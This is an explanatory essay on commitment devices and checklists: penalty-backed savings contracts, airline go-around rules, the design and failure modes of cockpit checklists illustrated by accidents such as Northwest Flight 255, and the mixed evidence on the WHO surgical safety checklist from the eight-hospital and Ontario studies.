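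John argues that the timing of the defaults counts against bad luck as an explanation, although poor households often face sudden expenses. More than half of the defaulters stopped right after the opening deposit, and most of the other clients completed their plans in full. Illness and lost income would have caused failures throughout the period. The contract also let clients leave without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move to another area or a natural disaster, but nobody did.

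John thinks it more likely that clients chose penalties that were too small for them, as the person who put her β at 0.55 did. Four in five picked the lowest penalty the bank allowed. To find out who understood their own weakness, John asked people how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant meals over two years and how they would be tempted to spread them. Among those whose answers to separate questions about money showed present bias, people who admitted to more temptation were less likely to sign up, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less. This fits the model well, although a hypothetical question about restaurants is a rough measure of self-knowledge. Salesmanship may also have contributed. A marketer sat in each client's home, and 45 of the 159 people who signed for the instalment account never paid the opening deposit.

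The evidence for present bias is mixed. In the SEED study, people chose between 200 pesos now and 250 in a month, and then between 200 pesos in six months and 250 in seven. About 28% were more impatient in the first choice than in the second, as the model predicts. Critics have proposed other reasons for such answers, such as the uncertainty of being paid later. Bryan and colleagues suggest checking whether the answers predict demand for commitment devices. They did in the SEED study, where people who reversed their choices were 12.5 percentage points more likely to open an account. John asked similar questions and found that present bias alone did not predict who would sign up. In her sample, 17% were more impatient about the present, but 19% were more impatient about the future, which present bias cannot explain. The model explains well how commitments fail, but short questionnaires do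 not reliably identify the people who need commitment devices.

Commitments seem to hold better when someone else sets the stakes. John's review includes a trial by Supreet Kaur and colleagues in which data-entry workers could choose a daily target and lose half of the day's earnings, a penalty set by the employer, if they missed it. Workers accepted such contracts 36% of the time, chose cautious targets and met 97% of them. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found something similar with students who had three tasks to finish in 21 days. Students who could set their own binding deadlines did better than students with a single deadline at the end, but those given evenly spaced deadlines by the researchers did best.

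### If-then plans

Many people who break a plan would keep it without any penalty if they remembered it at the right moment. An if-then plan, such as "If I reach the end of the taxiway, I will check the flaps," helps because the cue brings the action to mind and the person does not have to decide again. In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found a medium-to-large average effect of 0.65. A much larger 2025 analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found a range of effects, with 0.65 near the top.

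If-then plans cost almost nothing and carry no risk of a fine. However, they do not make skipping the task less attractive, so they help more with forgetting than with temptation. In the worked example, a reminder on the day would only lead the person to calculate again that the task is worth −1. An organisation can write if-then plans for its staff as rules that set a response to a stated condition, and airlines have a well-documented rule of this kind for landings.

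### The airline rule on unstable approaches

An aircraft coming in to land should be "stable" by a set height, meaning that it is on the correct path, close to its target speed and descending at a moderate rate, with its wheels and flaps in position. The Flight Safety Foundation's long-standing guideline puts the height at 1,000 feet above the ground when pilots are flying by instruments and 500 feet in clear weather. If the aircraft is not stable by then, or becomes unstable lower down, most airlines require the crew to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. Making this decision in advance spares a busy crew from having to make it close to the ground.

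Crews follow the rule in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017). On the Flight Safety Foundation's figures, 10,000 approaches would include about 400 unstable ones, and crews would go around in about 12 of them. These figures come from studies older than the 2017 report, but airlines that had tracked their own compliance told the project privately that it had long been between 3% and 5%.

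It is less clear how much harm this does. An earlier Foundation study concluded that a go-around would have prevented 83% of the cases over 16 years in which an aircraft ran off the runway. In just over half of the landing cases, though, the approach had been fully stable and the trouble began only at touchdown. Going around also carries risks, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in about one in ten go-arounds. Blajev and Curtis accept that crews should go around only when landing would be riskier.

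To find out why crews carry on, the project surveyed 2,340 pilots worldwide about their most recent unstable approach at or below the set height. If a pilot had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around within the past five years, the researchers randomly chose which kind of event the pilot should recall, so that differences between the answers would reflect the situations and not the type of pilot.

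The largest differences were in perceived risk. Pilots recalling a go-around rated how risky or unmanageable the instability was at 4.2 on a six-point scale, compared with 2.4 for pilots recalling a landing. Company pressure to land made no measurable difference, and pressure from colleagues made only a small one. The crew's conversation mattered more. Of the pilots who described a go-around, 56% remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13% of those who had landed.

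The survey cannot establish Blajev and Curtis's conclusion that pilots who land have lost awareness of the danger. The pilots who went around also reported wind shear, poor visibility and deviations from the flight path more often, so they may have seen more risk because their approaches were riskier. The events had happened about three years earlier, and a pilot who remembers landing safely may remember the approach as safer than it felt at the time.

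The pilots' opinions of the rule are also hard to interpret. Many thought the criteria unrealistic. Asked for their own limits, they said that an aircraft should be on its path by about 800 feet but that they could still correct its speed and rate of descent at around 500. Yet the pilots who had landed agreed with their company's policy about as much as those who had gone around (4.2 against 4.3 out of 6), and they tended to think afterwards that they should not have landed (4.2, against 1.4 for regret in the go-around group). Many seem to endorse the rule in general, doubt it at the height where it applies, and regret breaking it later. Lapse, drift and disagreement probably all contribute to pilots breaking the rule.

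Two accidents show how this can happen to experienced crews. Both are among the 19 that Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes analysed for NASA and summarised in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. In March 2000 a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 was too high on its approach to Burbank, California. At 1,000 feet it was more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the proper rate. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but kept quiet because the captain was already doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft landed more than 40 knots above its target speed, broke through a fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured. The year before, an American Airlines crew had continued its approach into a thunderstorm at Little Rock, Arkansas, and 11 people died. The first officer thought about telling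 the captain to go around, but if he spoke, it was too quietly for anyone to hear.

Berman and Dismukes found *plan continuation bias*, the tendency to carry on with a plan after circumstances have changed, in at least 9 of the 19 accidents. Part of it resembles present bias. A go-around brings certain delay and expense now, while landing brings only a very small chance of disaster, and people often take such a risk to avoid a certain minor loss. Each safe landing then makes the risk look more worth taking. But an unstable approach also takes up so much of a crew's attention that they may be unable to judge whether it will work out. The Burbank captain said afterwards that he had no idea he was going so fast. If so, a penalty would not have helped, because he did not know that he had met the condition for going around.

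The airlines did little to hold crews to the rule. Only about half of the pilots thought their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach. Few managers knew how often it happened, although 91% of their companies ran programmes to analyse flight data. Of the 128 managers whose answers the project analysed, 34 estimated the rate for the industry, and their average was 20%. Managers who estimated the rate for their own company averaged 34%. More than a third of managers did not claim to debrief every crew that broke the policy. Most managers who opened the survey did not complete it, and Blajev and Curtis suspect that those who did were more interested, in which case managers in general know even less.

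A couple of airlines told the project that their compliance was close to 100%, but the project did not name them or check the claim. If the claim is true, crews can follow the rule, and the 3% compliance rate elsewhere reflects how airlines manage it more than pilots' ability.

### When penalties backfire

A well-known study suggests that airlines should be cautious about fining pilots to solve the problem. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

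The worked example shows how this can happen. If someone would feel 2 units of guilt for not doing the task, that is just enough to make her do it. A fine of 0.9 that removes the guilt replaces a soft commitment that worked with a hard one that does not. A large fine might still have reduced lateness, so the study is evidence against small fines, not against penalties in general. It is also a single study of ten centres in one city.

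Control can cause resentment even without a fine. In a laboratory game devised by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one player decided how much money to pass to a second player, who received double the amount. The second player could first set a minimum. Most people passed on less when the second player had set a minimum than when the second player had trusted them, an effect Falk and Kosfeld called the hidden cost of control. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with several new groups of students. They found hidden costs again, but these were mostly too small to outweigh the benefit of the minimum, so the effect seems to be real but weaker than the original study implied.

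Both studies concern controls that one party imposes on another. A saver who chooses her own penalty has less reason to resent it. Workplace rules fall between these cases, and staff who helped write a rule, or at least agree with it, may react more like the saver.

### Choices for the designer

A decision made in advance takes effect only if someone notices when it applies. This was easy with John's savings account, because a bank can count missed deposits. Under a go-around rule, the people under most strain must notice several numbers at once and admit that they are out of range. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend automatic alerts, which they think could improve go-around decisions more than any other single measure. They also prefer calls that pilots must always make to those made only when something is wrong. When pilots call out only problems, a captain cannot tell whether a silent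 first officer sees none or is afraid to speak. Repeated calls are better than a single one at 1,000 feet, since an approach can become unstable after that.

The penalty has to outweigh the temptation on the day, and people tend to underestimate how large it must be. Kaur's study of data-entry workers suggests letting people choose a modest target and having someone else attach serious stakes to it. In aviation, a heavy penalty could discourage pilots from speaking frankly about what went wrong, and airlines need that information. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to follow up every landing from an unstable approach, but without punishment. A pilot who knows he will have to explain each one to a colleague faces a mild consequence that is prompt and certain. At a 2017 meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global standards for airlines, Curtis (2017) also proposed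 requiring airlines to track compliance and recommended that they set targets for it.

A commitment is weak if the person it binds can cancel it at will. Ulysses guarded against this by telling his crew to ignore him, but a captain who decides to land anyway usually doesn't have to persuade anyone. Giving someone else a say helps only if that person is willing to use it. In the Burbank and Little Rock accidents, the first officers did not challenge their captains effectively. It also helps if the enforcer gains nothing from the penalty. John sent the penalties to charity because many clients distrusted banks and would have suspected the bank of profiting from their failures. Organisations find it especially hard to bind themselves, because a company that makes a public promise, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause AI development under certain conditions, normally keeps the power to rewrite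 it.

Escape clauses exist because people are sometimes wrong when they commit themselves. Without one, people incur penalties for illness or bad weather and may stop respecting the commitment. But a vague clause gives those who want to back out an excuse to do so. The escape clause in John's contract named four events that a bank could verify, and nobody abused it, though the penalties were so small that few clients had much reason to try.

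Aviation experts disagree about how much flexibility pilots should have. Berman and Dismukes, writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, want airlines to publish their limits as firm rules, because pilots think they may bend a strong suggestion. Curtis asked for "shall" to be changed to "should" in the international guidance on stable approaches. An example in the 2017 report offers a way to reconcile these views. Suppose a policy requires a go-around if the wheels have not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could extend this to ten seconds if they all agree before starting the descent and the runway exceeds the length they need by a set margin. On a short, wet runway, the limit would stay at seven. This lets the crew judge the conditions while they still have time to think.

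## Writing and running a checklist: the cockpit

The checklist is aviation's main safeguard against forgetting a step, which a firm rule about when to abandon a landing doesn't prevent. Pilots usually trace it to the crash of Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber, at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. The aircraft had a lock to stop the wind moving its control surfaces while it was parked, and the experienced crew took off without releasing it. It climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing two of the men on board. Army pilots responded by writing short lists of steps to check at each stage of a flight.

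Checklists became standard long before anyone studied how to design them. For *Cockpit Checklists* (1993), Degani and Wiener searched American and western European databases and found no research on checklist design. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports.

### Two ways to run a list

With a do-list, or read-do list, pilots read each step and then do it. In the other checklist method, challenge and response, they first set up the aircraft from memory, working across the panels in a fixed order called a *flow*. Then one pilot reads each item on the list aloud (the challenge), and the other looks at the control and states its position (the response). The first pilot should also look at the control.

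Airlines use challenge and response for most routine lists and read-do mainly for emergencies, which pilots meet too rarely to rely on a practised flow. Degani and Wiener identify two layers of protection in challenge and response. The pilots go over the settings twice, once from memory and once with the list, and each pilot checks the other. Read-do lacks the first layer, so an interrupted crew can easily skip an item without noticing.

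The checklist usually covers only part of the flow. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes an airline whose pilots, during the descent, had to turn on the seat belt sign, check the cabin pressure and scan the flight instruments for failure warnings. The checklist that followed repeated the first two steps but not the scan, so a pilot who skipped the flow and went straight to the checklist would miss the scan.

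### Choosing and ordering the items

A checklist for verifying that an aircraft is ready should in principle cover everything that has to be ready, but pilots hurry through long lists or skip them. Some older aircraft had as many as 76 items to check before starting the engines. Airlines disagree about what to include. Some list the pilots' shoulder harnesses, while others leave them out because they think pilots fasten them by habit and that forgetting them would rarely cause an accident. Boeing's manual for the 757 left out anything that the aircraft's computers monitored, but some airlines put those items back because computers can fail.

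Degani and Wiener suggest dividing long lists into shorter ones and grouping items by system. They also suggest repeating a very few items, such as the flaps, that could cause a crash if missed. Pilots call these "killer items". Degani and Wiener admit that repeating items conflicts with keeping lists short, and warn that pilots may take an item less seriously if they have to check it several times.

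The best order is also a compromise between the layout of the cockpit and the timing of events outside it. Following the layout lets the pilot's eyes and hands move steadily across the panels, so a skipped item leaves an obvious gap. But an item can then come up too early. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel truck had come, put it off and carried on with the list. About ten minutes after take-off, the flight engineer noticed that nobody had refuelled the aircraft. The crew reported that fuel arrived after the list was finished on about three-quarters of the airline's departures from Denver, so crews there routinely had to rely on memory.

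When these principles conflict, Degani and Wiener would usually put the most critical items first. A sensible captain calls for a list at a quiet moment, so the first item is the most likely to get done, and the risk of interruption grows with each later item. For a similar reason, they want crews to finish the critical lists well before they reach the runway. Several airlines had crews run the take-off list on the runway or just before entering it, when they also had to listen to the controller and watch for landing aircraft.

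Degani and Wiener want the pilot to respond with the actual setting, because it is easy to say "set" or "checked" without looking. The last item should announce that the list is complete, since a paper card gives no other sign of it. The table shows how these rules might work on two lists for an imaginary jet.

| Checklist | Challenge | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Flaps | "Eleven, eleven, slat light on" (both pilots) |
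| Taxi | Flight controls | "Full movement, all directions" |
| Taxi | Trim | "Five point two" |
| Taxi | Take-off speeds | "One forty-one, one forty-six, one fifty-three" |
| Taxi | Taxi checklist | "Complete" |
| Before take-off | Flaps | "Eleven, eleven, slat light on" (both pilots) |
| Before take-off | Cabin crew | "Seated" |
| Before take-off | Before take-off checklist | "Complete" |

The response to "Flaps" gives the position of the handle, the reading on the gauge and the state of the light, so a pilot must check all three to answer honestly. Touching or pointing to each one makes it harder to skip. The flaps item appears twice because a late change of runway can change the setting. The second item on the taxi list would have revealed the Model 299's lock.

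### Returning to a list after an interruption

In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah because the wing tanks were empty, although the centre tank still held plenty of fuel. The crew restarted the engines at 12,000 feet. The first officer had been running the climb checklist alone, as the airline required, and had planned to pause partway through until the captain called for the flaps. After that call and then a radio message, he went back to the list and apparently missed the switches for the centre tank's pumps.

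The safest response to an interruption is to start the list again. Barshi (2021), a NASA psychologist, points out in the column *Insight* that crews often lack the time to do this and usually feel sure of where they stopped. They can be wrong, because a pilot on the third flight of the day may clearly remember setting a switch when the memory is from the second flight.

A physical reminder is more reliable. Barshi suggests keeping a finger on the last completed item or wedging the card between the throttles. Dismukes and Berman advise pilots to pause before turning away and decide when and where to resume. They add that a reminder works only if people look at it. Many pilots turn on the taxi light when a controller clears them to land, so they can check later whether they have permission. Berman saw several pilots do this, but only one habitually looked at the switch at a fixed point in the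 approach.

### Northwest Flight 255

None of this helps if the crew never starts the checklist. On the evening of 16 August 1987, Northwest Flight 255 left its gate at Detroit for Phoenix with 155 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a busy taxi. The controller assigned a different runway, the shortest of the three, and the first officer had to check whether the aircraft was light enough to use it. He also had to get new weather information by radio. The captain then missed a turn, and the controller gave the crew another route.

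The captain should have called for the taxi checklist, and the first officer should have asked about it when he didn't. The cockpit voice recorder picked up neither the call nor the question. It recorded passing remarks about two items, the take-off speeds and the trim, but nothing about the flaps, whose handle nobody had moved. The flaps came first on the list and needed an answer from both pilots.

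Until eight months earlier, the flaps had also been on the list that crews ran just before take-off. The airline had moved the item to the taxi list to give crews less to do near the runway, keeping it on both lists during the changeover. The reasoning was sensible, but the change left a killer item with only one check. On Flight 255 the first officer went through the take-off list, though the captain had not called for it, so a second flaps item might have saved the aircraft.

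A stall warning began half a second after the wheels left the ground. About 14 seconds after lift-off, the left wing hit a light pole beyond the runway. The crash killed 154 people on board and two on the ground. The only survivor from the aircraft was a four-year-old girl. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would have cleared the pole by about 600 feet if the flaps and slats had been set correctly.

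An automatic voice should have warned the pilots as they began the take-off. An off-duty pilot had heard it announce "flaps, flaps" after the aircraft landed at Saginaw earlier that evening, but at Detroit it was silent because that part of the warning system had no power. The NTSB traced the failure to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat but could not determine why no current had passed through it. Someone might have switched the breaker off to silence a nuisance alarm, a brief overload might have tripped it, or a film on its contacts might have blocked the current even though it looked closed.

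The checklist that the crew ran before starting the engines included checking the circuit breakers. The first officer spent no more than two seconds on the two panels behind the captain. He might have missed a tripped breaker, or it might have tripped later. According to *Safety Pilot Landmark Accidents*, a series from the American pilots' association AOPA, the US aviation regulator afterwards required crews to test the warning before every take-off.

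Wiener, who testified at the NTSB's hearing, described a more general danger from reliable equipment. Pilots are supposed to call out when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, and a chime sounds slightly later in case they forget. He had seen pilots wait for the chime before making the call, using it as the main safeguard instead of a backup.

### Sixty ordinary flights

Accident reports contain little information about how often such omissions happen when nothing goes wrong. To find out, Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit's spare seat at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. He noted every deviation from the company's written procedures that he could see, including trivial ones and some that were probably justified. He and Dismukes mostly call these deviations rather than errors, because some may have been appropriate and others hard to avoid.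 They did not separate slips from deliberate deviations, since they could seldom tell what the pilot had intended.

Berman recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. Every flight had at least one, and the worst had 38. "Primary procedures" in the table means the basic work of flying, navigating, communicating and setting up the aircraft. "Monitoring" means keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot.

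| Category | Deviations | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Primary procedures | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

The overall trapping rate slightly overstates how often the crews caught deviations, because it includes 17 caught by air traffic controllers and 11 that Berman pointed out himself. The two pilots caught 129 between them, about 14%.

The rate also combines very different failures. Pilots or others caught 14 of 18 wrong entries on the panel that controls the autopilot and 32 of 62 mistakes in setting up the aircraft's systems, but only 1 of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong entry stays visible until someone corrects it, while a missed call is soon too late to make. Pilots must also decide whether a small departure from procedure is worth mentioning, since constant correction can create tension in the crew. The low rates for monitoring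 and checklists therefore do not show that pilots would ignore a serious error. The result for system settings is more worrying because checklists are supposed to catch these mistakes, and nearly half went uncorrected.

When monitoring, captains trapped 27.9% of the flying first officer's deviations, while first officers trapped only 12.1% of the flying captain's. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed less or kept quiet more. In earlier simulator studies, pilots of both ranks most often said they had kept quiet because the error was too minor to mention, but first officers were less likely to challenge an error that would embarrass the captain. Decades of training in teamwork and speaking up, known as crew resource management, had evidently not closed the gap.

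Crews who deviated more before take-off also tended to deviate more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews, but pilots new to their aircraft or rank did no worse than their colleagues. Crews on late flights also did no worse, which is surprising given how often haste appears in accident reports. However, the study included only 15 late flights and could easily have missed a modest effect.

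The counts are rough. Berman worked alone, so nobody could check his judgement, and he noticed more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best. He used the direction of pilots' heads to judge whether they were looking at a switch. The pilots had also agreed to let him watch, and if they responded to an observer as hospital staff do, their everyday practice was probably worse than what he saw.

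### The two commonest checklist failures

| Checklist deviation | Number | Trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Running a verification list as a to-do list | 48 | 1 |
| Responding without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitting an item or doing it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Starting the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Running the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Not calling for the list | 13 | 10 |

Crews usually noticed when nobody had called for a checklist, the failure that caused the Flight 255 crash, but they were much worse at noticing when they had run one badly.

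The most common failure was to skip all or part of the flow and set the switches while reading the list. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, a summary for airline readers, suggest that many people find it hard to check something carefully twice within a few minutes. Combining the two passes feels efficient, especially in a hurry. One airline's list repeated almost the whole flow, which made the second pass look pointless. At another airline, most crews combined the passes for one particular list. When nearly everyone departs from a procedure, the airline should check whether the procedure is at fault before blaming the pilots.

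Pilots may respond without looking for several reasons. They may remember setting the switch moments earlier and see no need to check it, or they may be remembering an earlier flight. After thousands of repetitions, they can also answer automatically. One captain answered "Closed" to "Doors?" while looking down at his flight bag, although a cargo door was open. The first officer caught the mistake. On Delta Flight 1141, whose crew also took off without flaps, the first officer answered the challenge in less than a second.

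A pilot can also look at a switch and misread it. Another captain answered "On" while looking directly at a switch that was off. He had probably seen it in the right position on almost every previous flight, and people who glance quickly can see what they expect. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said this had happened to them.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Dismukes and Berman call them "somewhat speculative", and they had no chance to ask the crews why they acted as they did. Running a list from memory is clearly a violation. The other deviations could be slips, habits or deliberate short cuts, and a reminder would prevent only some of these.

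### How much the deviations matter

Dismukes and Berman caution against treating 15 deviations per flight as a sign of carelessness. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, each of which pilots could get wrong in several ways. They therefore estimate that pilots erred on probably well under 1% of opportunities for error, which is normal for skilled work.

That figure depends on how one counts opportunities. The average flight had 3.2 checklist deviations, and dividing that by 197 gives about 1.6%. The rate falls below 1% only if each challenge or response counts as several opportunities. The average also hides much higher rates for some tasks. Pilots missed the 1,000-foot call, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time, as Wiener had described two decades earlier.

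Even so, the low rate is a fair defence of the pilots. It is a poorer measure of how well the checklists worked, since a checklist exists to catch the few errors that skilled people still make. The 30 uncorrected mistakes in system settings amount to one every two flights. Some involved checklist items, so the crew had missed them twice.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found no discernible outcome for 89%. Another 2% led to further errors. The remaining 9%, or 44 deviations (about 1.4 per flight), put the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong heading or an unstable approach.

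The 89% reflects how much protection the other safeguards provide. A missed altitude call is harmless if someone has set the autopilot correctly, but the same omission can be fatal when those safeguards fail. On one of the 60 flights, a first officer left the cabin pressure system in the wrong mode, and the crew missed it on two checklists. In August 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 missed a similar wrong setting during their preparations and again on two checklists. They apparently mistook the cabin pressure alarm for a different warning, kept climbing and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

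### What the NASA researchers recommend

Berman and Dismukes doubt that telling pilots to follow the procedures will achieve much, because it changes none of the conditions that lead to shortcuts. They suggest removing unnecessary repetition from verification lists and explaining why the remaining items need a second look, so that crews stop using them as to-do lists. Airlines should also say which items a pilot may answer from memory. Written procedures are often vague about this, so a pilot may not know that answering from memory breaks a rule.

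To keep pilots from responding without looking, they recommend slowing down and pointing to each item being checked. Berman saw one first officer point to each switch on the overhead panel as he called it out, which drew both pilots' eyes to it. At some airlines, one pilot points to a newly entered altitude and the other reads it back.

The wording should also make partial checks less likely. At one airline, the item "Hydraulics" covered switches above the pilots' heads and gauges in front of them, and some pilots gave the full response after checking only the switches. The researchers would split such items or require a separate answer for each part. But splitting items makes the list longer, which makes it easier to miss something.

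To help first officers speak up, some captains begin by saying that they expect to make mistakes and that the first officer's job is to catch them. The researchers recommend this, and suggest that instructors secretly ask one pilot to make an error in the simulator to see whether the other notices. The exercise gives pilots feedback they seldom get on ordinary flights, where a skipped check usually does no harm. It works only if the airline also assesses checklist use on its regular check flights, since pilots quickly learn what their company cares about.

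These proposals follow sensibly from the observations, but Dismukes and Berman did not test them, and they call for experiments. Earlier revisions give a partial indication of what redesign can do. Many airlines revised their checklists after Degani and Wiener's study, and Dismukes and Berman had the impression that design had improved considerably. Yet Berman still saw pilots answering without looking and using verification lists as to-do lists, as Degani and Wiener had. Neither study can show whether these practices had become less common.

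The later evidence is discouraging but limited. Barshi wrote in 2021 that checklist errors had increased in recent voluntary reports to NASA, including cases where crews reached the runway and found that they had not set the flaps. He gave no figures, and the increase may partly reflect greater willingness to report.

### Electronic checklists

With an electronic checklist, pilots have less to remember. On the more advanced kind, sensors detect the position of certain switches, and the display shows completed items in green and unfinished ones in white. Pilots can see where they stopped, and a postponed item can stay in view. This should help with interruptions and omitted items, but Dismukes and Berman could not test whether it does, because only one of their 60 flights had an electronic list. They also worry that pilots who trust the display will become careless about the flow, much as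 some came to wait for the altitude chime.

Early electronic checklists still relied on the crew to open the right one. Barshi describes Boeing 777s that rolled onto the runway with their flaps retracted. In some cases the screen was still showing the list for after engine start, because something had interrupted the pilots before they opened the next one. Boeing changed the design for the 787, which uses its GPS position to detect when it is near the departure runway and then displays the before take-off list automatically.

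This solves the problem of forgetting to open the list, but not every item has a sensor, and a sensor may not show whether a setting is right for the particular flight. Barshi notes that crews sometimes set the flaps correctly for a different take-off from the one they are about to make. A pilot still has to catch that by comparing the flap position with the setting calculated for the runway in use.

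## Whether checklists save lives: the evidence from surgery

Airline crashes are so rare that it is hard to tell whether a better checklist prevents them. Deaths after surgery are common enough that hospitals are a better place to find out whether checklists save lives. The two best-known studies had different results. At eight hospitals that tried a surgical checklist in 2007–08, the death rate fell by almost half. When the Canadian province of Ontario pushed all its hospitals to adopt one, the rate barely changed.

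### The three pauses

The best-known surgical checklist comes from the WHO. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes its 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points in an operation.

| Pause | What the team confirms | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before the anaesthetic | Identity, operation, site and consent; oxygen monitor; allergies; airway problems; risk of heavy bleeding | The wrong patient or site, an allergic reaction, a patient who is hard to ventilate |
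| Time out, before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and operation again; each profession's concerns; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display | A missed antibiotic, missing equipment, a risk that only one person knows about |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves | Operation performed; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen labels; equipment faults; plans for recovery | A sponge left inside the patient, a mislabelled specimen, a poor handover |

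Most of these items have a right answer that someone can verify, like those on a cockpit checklist. The exceptions are the invitations to raise concerns, which are meant to get people talking. A surgeon can complete these items by saying "No concerns" without thinking.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in up to four operating rooms at each of eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. They collected results for 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. Between the two periods, the researchers told local leaders where their hospital was falling short and helped them train staff. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

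Some of the changes in care could explain this. Staff gave antibiotics correctly in 83% of cases, up from 56%. At one hospital the figure rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another hospital, teams took all six safety steps tracked by the researchers in 94% of operations both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork may explain that drop, but so may chance or the extra attention that comes with being in a study.

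The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year so that gradual improvements in surgery could not explain so large a change. They found that the results held whether or not a data collector was in the room, though staff may try harder throughout a study they know about. The death rates are based on small numbers, roughly 56 deaths before the checklist was introduced and 32 after. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

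### The Ontario study

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, which in effect obliged them to have one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted its checklist and the other starting three months after. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%.

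The researchers report the change in deaths as an odds ratio, the odds of dying in the later period divided by the odds in the earlier one. Because deaths were rare, this is almost the same as the ratio of the two death rates. The odds ratio was 0.91, or about 9% fewer deaths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with anything from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. At the old death rate, about 755 patients would have died after the 106,370 operations in the later period. The estimate corresponds to 68 fewer deaths, and the interval runs from about 150 fewer to about 23 more.

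The Ontario figures are strong evidence against an effect as large as the one in 2009, which would need a ratio of about 0.53, but they do not show that the checklist had no effect. They fit a one-in-ten reduction in surgical deaths slightly better than they fit no effect, and a reduction of that size would make the checklist well worth having.

The two studies' results also overlap a little. A rough calculation from the death counts at the eight hospitals gives an interval of about 0.35 to 0.83, so a true reduction of a little under 20% would just about fit both.

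For complications, the odds ratio was 0.97, with an interval of 0.90 to 1.03, which is consistent with a reduction of at most 10%. (The article's main text gives the lower end as 0.80, but only the abstract's 0.90 fits the estimate.) However, Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which they admit are less reliable than patients' charts.

### Why the results differ

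One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked off the checklist without using it. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, argued this in an editorial published with the study. The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes* quotes his view that the list probably failed because "it was not actually used". Ontario's hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Leape cited a British study in which compliance was 55% for the checks before surgery and 9% for those afterwards, and a Dutch study in which teams fully completed the list in 39% of operations.

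Hospitals can overstate how fully their surgical teams use the checklist. Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists* says that Alberta's hospitals reported nearly 100% compliance until an observational audit found that teams had completed the list properly in 41% of operations. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compares video of gynaecological operations with the hospital's electronic records. The videos showed that teams always held the first two pauses but covered an average of only 47% of the list's items, while the records showed 89%.

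Nobody made comparable observations across Ontario, so Leape's explanation is an inference, though a reasonable one. It would be stronger if proper use clearly saved lives. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that in the Dutch study, the odds of death fell by more than half among patients whose teams completed the list (odds ratio 0.44) but did not fall when the list was incomplete (1.09). However, teams may be more likely to skip items when a patient is bleeding or deteriorating, and such patients are more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues think this selection explains much of the difference.

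Leape also thought three months was too short for any benefit to appear. Urbach and colleagues got similar results in Ontario when they tried longer and shorter periods, which is evidence against this. Haynes and colleagues started collecting data in the first week of using the list and still found a large effect. Teams with less training may learn more slowly, but anyone who accepts the rapid improvement reported in 2009 needs a reason to expect a much slower one in Ontario.

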